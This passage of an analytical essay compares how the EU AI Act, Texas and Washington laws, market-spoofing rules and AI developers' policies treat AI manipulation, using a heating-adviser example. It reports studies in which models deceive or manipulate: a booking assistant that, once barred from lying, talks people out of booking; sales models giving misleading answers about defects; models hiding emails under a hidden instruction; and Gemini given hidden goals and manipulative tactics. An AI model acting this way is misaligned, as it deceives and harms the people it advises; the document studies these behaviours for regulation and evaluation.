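According to the European Commission's guidelines, the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, to the *deployer* (an organisation that uses the system in its work), or to the system itself, "within the implicit objectives it may pursue". The Act's definition of an AI system refers to implicit as well as explicit objectives, so a system could have a manipulative objective that nobody programmed. This is close to an as-if intention, but the Commission doesn't explain how an authority would identify one. It does warn against looking for a manipulative objective in the product's stated purpose, since a company that wants to manipulate people is unlikely to disclose this in the instructions.

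Only people and organisations can pay fines, so even after finding an objective in the system, a regulator must decide who is liable. Suppose a heating company instructs a general-purpose chatbot to frighten customers into ruinous purchases. The company, as the deployer, is the obvious one to fine, but the chatbot's provider also has duties. The Commission expects the provider to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse and to prohibit manipulative uses in its terms.

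The user's state of mind matters much less. If a man gets the same chatbot to write messages that will scare his elderly mother out of using gas, he is the only person who clearly intends the influence, but he has no duties as a deployer under the Act because his use is personal. That exclusion wouldn't apply if what he did was a crime, and the provider's duties remain in either case.

### What the critics wanted

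*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, by Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman, criticised the June 2023 draft for leaving its main terms undefined. One was "personality traits", which the draft protected from exploitation by AI systems. The final text of that protection refers instead to age, disability and social or economic situation, but the Act still doesn't define "purposefully manipulative".

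Franklin and his co-authors proposed to define manipulation using three of Carroll and colleagues' features: incentives, intent and covertness. They recognised that guilt trips are a problem for the covertness criterion. The final Act handles guilt trips better, because its recital also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The disagreement over deception is larger. Franklin and his co-authors wanted to define it as an intentional act, whereas the Commission thinks a deceptive effect can be enough.

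They also objected that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change what someone wants today without affecting what she does until years later. The guidelines partly meet this objection, because they cover interference with how people form opinions and beliefs and don't require the harm to appear quickly. But the ban still requires a decision that the person wouldn't otherwise have made. If an adviser leaves the householder with an irrational dread of gas, and she has no plans to replace her boiler, it is hard to identify such a decision. This seems to be a gap, though lawmakers who wanted to protect preferences would have to explain why advertising and education could still change them.

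### Two American states

The manipulation section of Texas's AI governance act requires intent. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm somebody else or commit a crime (FindLaw, *Manipulation of Human Behavior*). The governor signed the act in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Plural Policy, *HB 149*, 2025).

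The section's title mentions manipulation, but its text doesn't refer to any manipulative technique. A developer that built a chatbot to encourage burglary would break the rule even if the chatbot used only sincere arguments. The rule wouldn't cover a chatbot built to sell heat pumps with fake deadlines. It also wouldn't cover a chatbot that had learned to encourage self-harm because some users rewarded it for doing so, unless somebody had intended that result.

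The harder case is a developer that discovers what its chatbot has learned and leaves it running because users like it. In the Model Penal Code's terms, "intentionally aims" seems to mean purpose, not knowledge. The developer could say that it was aiming at popularity and merely knew about the self-harm. A court might not believe this, or might infer the aim from the decision to carry on, but the developer would have an argument under this wording that it would not have under the EU's rule.

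Texas's rule about intent is at least easier to obey. A developer that doesn't want to encourage crime can be confident that it is acting lawfully without predicting how millions of people will react to its product. But the rule is weakest against influence that nobody planned.

Washington's HB 2225, which the governor has signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027, IAPP's *A View from DC* reports. It regulates companion chatbots, which use humanlike responses to sustain a relationship with someone over many conversations. An operator that knows a user is under 18, or directs its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". Mayer Brown (2026) quotes a description of these as techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". The law lists examples, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts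 Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

This rule doesn't depend on what anyone intended. An operator has to look for the techniques whether or not it knew its chatbot was using them. A tester can check transcripts against a list of examples without deciding what the chatbot was trying to do.

A weakness of lists is that a chatbot that learns from rewards might find other techniques when it has to stop using the listed ones. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a booking assistant that could no longer lie about successful bookings began talking people out of booking instead. Washington's general description should help, since the examples are not meant to be complete. But that description depends on an effect, so an operator relying on it has to find out whether a technique prolongs a relationship, not just whether it is listed. Somebody also has to decide which ways of prolonging a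 relationship are manipulative, because being interesting to talk to also prolongs one.

### Decoy orders

Financial regulators have faced a similar choice about trading. Since 2010, US law has banned *spoofing*, which means placing a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. A trader who wants to sell might place a large order to buy, so that others think demand is rising, and withdraw it once the price has gone up. Traders also often cancel orders for innocent reasons, so the law has to use intent to distinguish spoofing from normal trading. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, in the first criminal case under this rule, after the programmer of his software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys.

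The EU's Market Abuse Regulation focuses more on the signal an order sends. Placing an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading impression of supply, demand or price. Traders have a defence if they can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice.

If a trading program learned to place decoy orders because they were profitable, the European definition could easily apply. An American prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the orders to be cancelled, which might be impossible if the program's owner had only told it to make money.

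The European approach would be harder to apply to beliefs about heating. Other traders take a large buy order as a fairly definite sign that someone wants to buy, so it is misleading if nobody does. A comparison of boilers and heat pumps can mislead by what it emphasises even if all its figures are correct, and people will disagree about the right emphasis. But the way the defence works might be worth copying. Once an authority had shown that a phrase was likely to mislead people, the company would have to give a legitimate reason for using it, and the authority wouldn't have to prove a bad one.

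### Rules that developers write for themselves

AI developers have also published rules about manipulation. Those in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, mainly concern technique. Claude is not supposed to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and it may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, something has probably gone wrong.

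An adviser can use the disclosure check while it is still writing, without first settling what its own intentions are. The candid adviser could tell the householder why it had put running costs first, but the selling adviser could not if it wanted its slant to work. The check is less reliable for a model that believes its own justifications. If the models that Williams and colleagues trained believed theirs for giving harmful advice, they might be comfortable disclosing what they were doing.

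OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, starts from the assistant's aims. The 2025 text forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, for example through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. The phrase "of its own" limits the rule. The selling adviser is pursuing the heating company's agenda, so a strict reader might say that the rule doesn't apply to it. The Model Spec's separate honesty rules would then have to cover the slanted figures.

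Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concerns what a model can do, not how it should behave in a conversation. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The threshold depends mainly on effects. If the candid and selling advisers ran on the same network with different instructions, the framework would treat them as one model.

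### Tactics and changed minds

Developers need measurements to tell whether a model is close to such a threshold. A Google DeepMind study published in March 2026 measured technique and effect separately in one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India, and asked them about public policies, investments or food supplements.

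Roughly a third of the participants read a set of cards. Another third talked to a model that the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told to use particular manipulative tactics. The rest talked to the model when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and had been told not to deceive people or make things up. The cards were also one-sided, so the study did not compare the conversations with neutral reading.

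To measure technique, the researchers had a second language model check Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They did this only for public policy, where they had tested the second model's accuracy against human judgements. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given just a goal and a ban on deception. Although the study defines manipulation as deliberate, this count includes tactics whether or not Gemini used them deliberately.

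To measure effect, the researchers compared people's views before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. They also gave people the chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The results varied by topic:

- Public policy: both versions of Gemini beat the cards on three of the four measures. There was no significant difference between the two versions, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often.
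- Investments: these produced the largest effects. Both versions beat the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to stake a bonus. The instruction to use tactics made a significant difference only to strengthening.
- Supplements: the version without the instruction did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The version with it reversed more views than either alternative. Neither version made a significant difference to what people did.

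Results from one country also did not reliably predict results in another. Those from India differed significantly from those from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

So the two measures didn't consistently move together, and the results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to come to agree with Gemini when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These correlations, which the researchers treated as exploratory, don't show that appeals to fear backfire, because Gemini may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

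Neither number measures manipulation on its own. Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes of mind that came from good arguments. The first measure would probably miss an adviser that manipulated people by omission, which isn't one of the eight tactics. The EU's rule requires a forbidden technique, a distorted decision and a plausible causal link between them. Finding many tactics in a model's replies, or many changed decisions, doesn't by itself establish that the tactics changed the decisions.

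### The same model in a different task

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) treated manipulation as a property of models' outputs and explicitly made no claims about what the models believed or intended. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six leading models in six simulated tasks.

In the sales task, which is the closest to the heating example, a model represents a seller and has a file listing the product's real features and known defects. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and fixed rules classify each answer as accurate, misleading or false. In another task, the model argues for a false claim before a jury of other models, and its score depends on how far it shifts their beliefs. In a third, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens according to how much each claims to value them, and a claim counts as manipulative if it is more than 10% too high.

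The researchers varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), the reward for success, and how much success depended on manipulation. They ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each of the first five tasks. If manipulativeness were a stable trait, the rankings should have been similar. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, which is almost no relationship (1 would mean identical rankings). The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in sales.

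With only six models, each of these correlations is a rough estimate. The tasks also measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement between rankings. The sales score counts bad answers, the debate score counts changed beliefs, and the score in another task, about contributing to a common fund, seems to measure selfishness more than manipulation. Even so, a developer couldn't use a low score in one task as evidence that its model would behave well in another.

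What made models manipulate also seemed to depend on the task. In the sales, debate and committee tasks, where models could distort facts, the biggest influence was how inconvenient the truth was. In the bargaining and common-fund tasks, rewards or instructions mattered more. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant once Zaman and colleagues accounted for the small number of tasks. But they correctly predicted how all six models would behave in a sixth task, which involved sorting emails. A hidden instruction gave the model a reason to bury messages on a certain topic. Claude almost never did so, while four of the other five models often did when the instructions permitted it.

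In the sales task, models gave more misleading answers when the product was defective and honest answers would lose the sale. A heating adviser may therefore look candid if it is tested only on houses where a heat pump is a good choice, since honest answers there would not lose the sale.

### The four advisers

The standards classify the four advisers differently. The table assumes that the selling adviser slants its figures, the interested adviser writes a fair comparison without mentioning its stake, and the blind adviser uses the frightening phrase that training selected.

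| Standard | Candid | Selling | Interested | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Allowed | Banned if significant harm is likely | Allowed | Probably banned if significant harm is likely |
| Texas's intent rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A list of forbidden techniques | Allowed | Depends on the list | Allowed | Depends on the list |
| Anthropic's method and disclosure rules | Allowed | Forbidden | Doubtful | Forbidden |
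| OpenAI's rule against agendas | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Counting manipulative tactics | Low score | Depends on the tactics | Low score | High score |
| Measuring changed beliefs | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |

Texas's rule covers none of the advisers, because buying a heat pump isn't self-harm, violence or a crime. Washington's law wouldn't cover them either, because a heating adviser is not a companion and the householder is not a child. The table's row for lists therefore describes what a similar law about sales might do. DeepMind's threshold isn't in the table because it applies to the underlying model before anyone has turned it into an adviser.

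The last row doesn't separate good advice from bad. Counting tactics can misclassify the candid adviser, because a true warning about carbon monoxide might look like an appeal to fear. Whoever counts the tactics has to know whether the danger is real and how serious it is, and a transcript doesn't always show that.

Most of the standards would permit what the interested adviser does, because its comparison is fair and it neither uses a bad technique nor distorts the householder's decision. OpenAI's rule might apply if the adviser's stake counts as an agenda of its own. The disclosure check is more useful, because if the adviser would rather the householder didn't know that it gains when she gives up on gas, its advice deserves a closer look. The blind adviser has nothing to feel uncomfortable about disclosing, because it predicts nothing about her. Anthropic's rule about exploiting weaknesses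 would still forbid its frightening phrase, but somebody other than the adviser would have to notice it.

The heating engineer is a hard case for nearly all of these standards because only accurate figures could persuade him. The selling adviser gives him accurate figures, so it passes any test of technique or harm in that conversation. It might still violate an intent rule broader than Texas's because it is indifferent to the truth, which matters to the next customer even if the engineer has no complaint.
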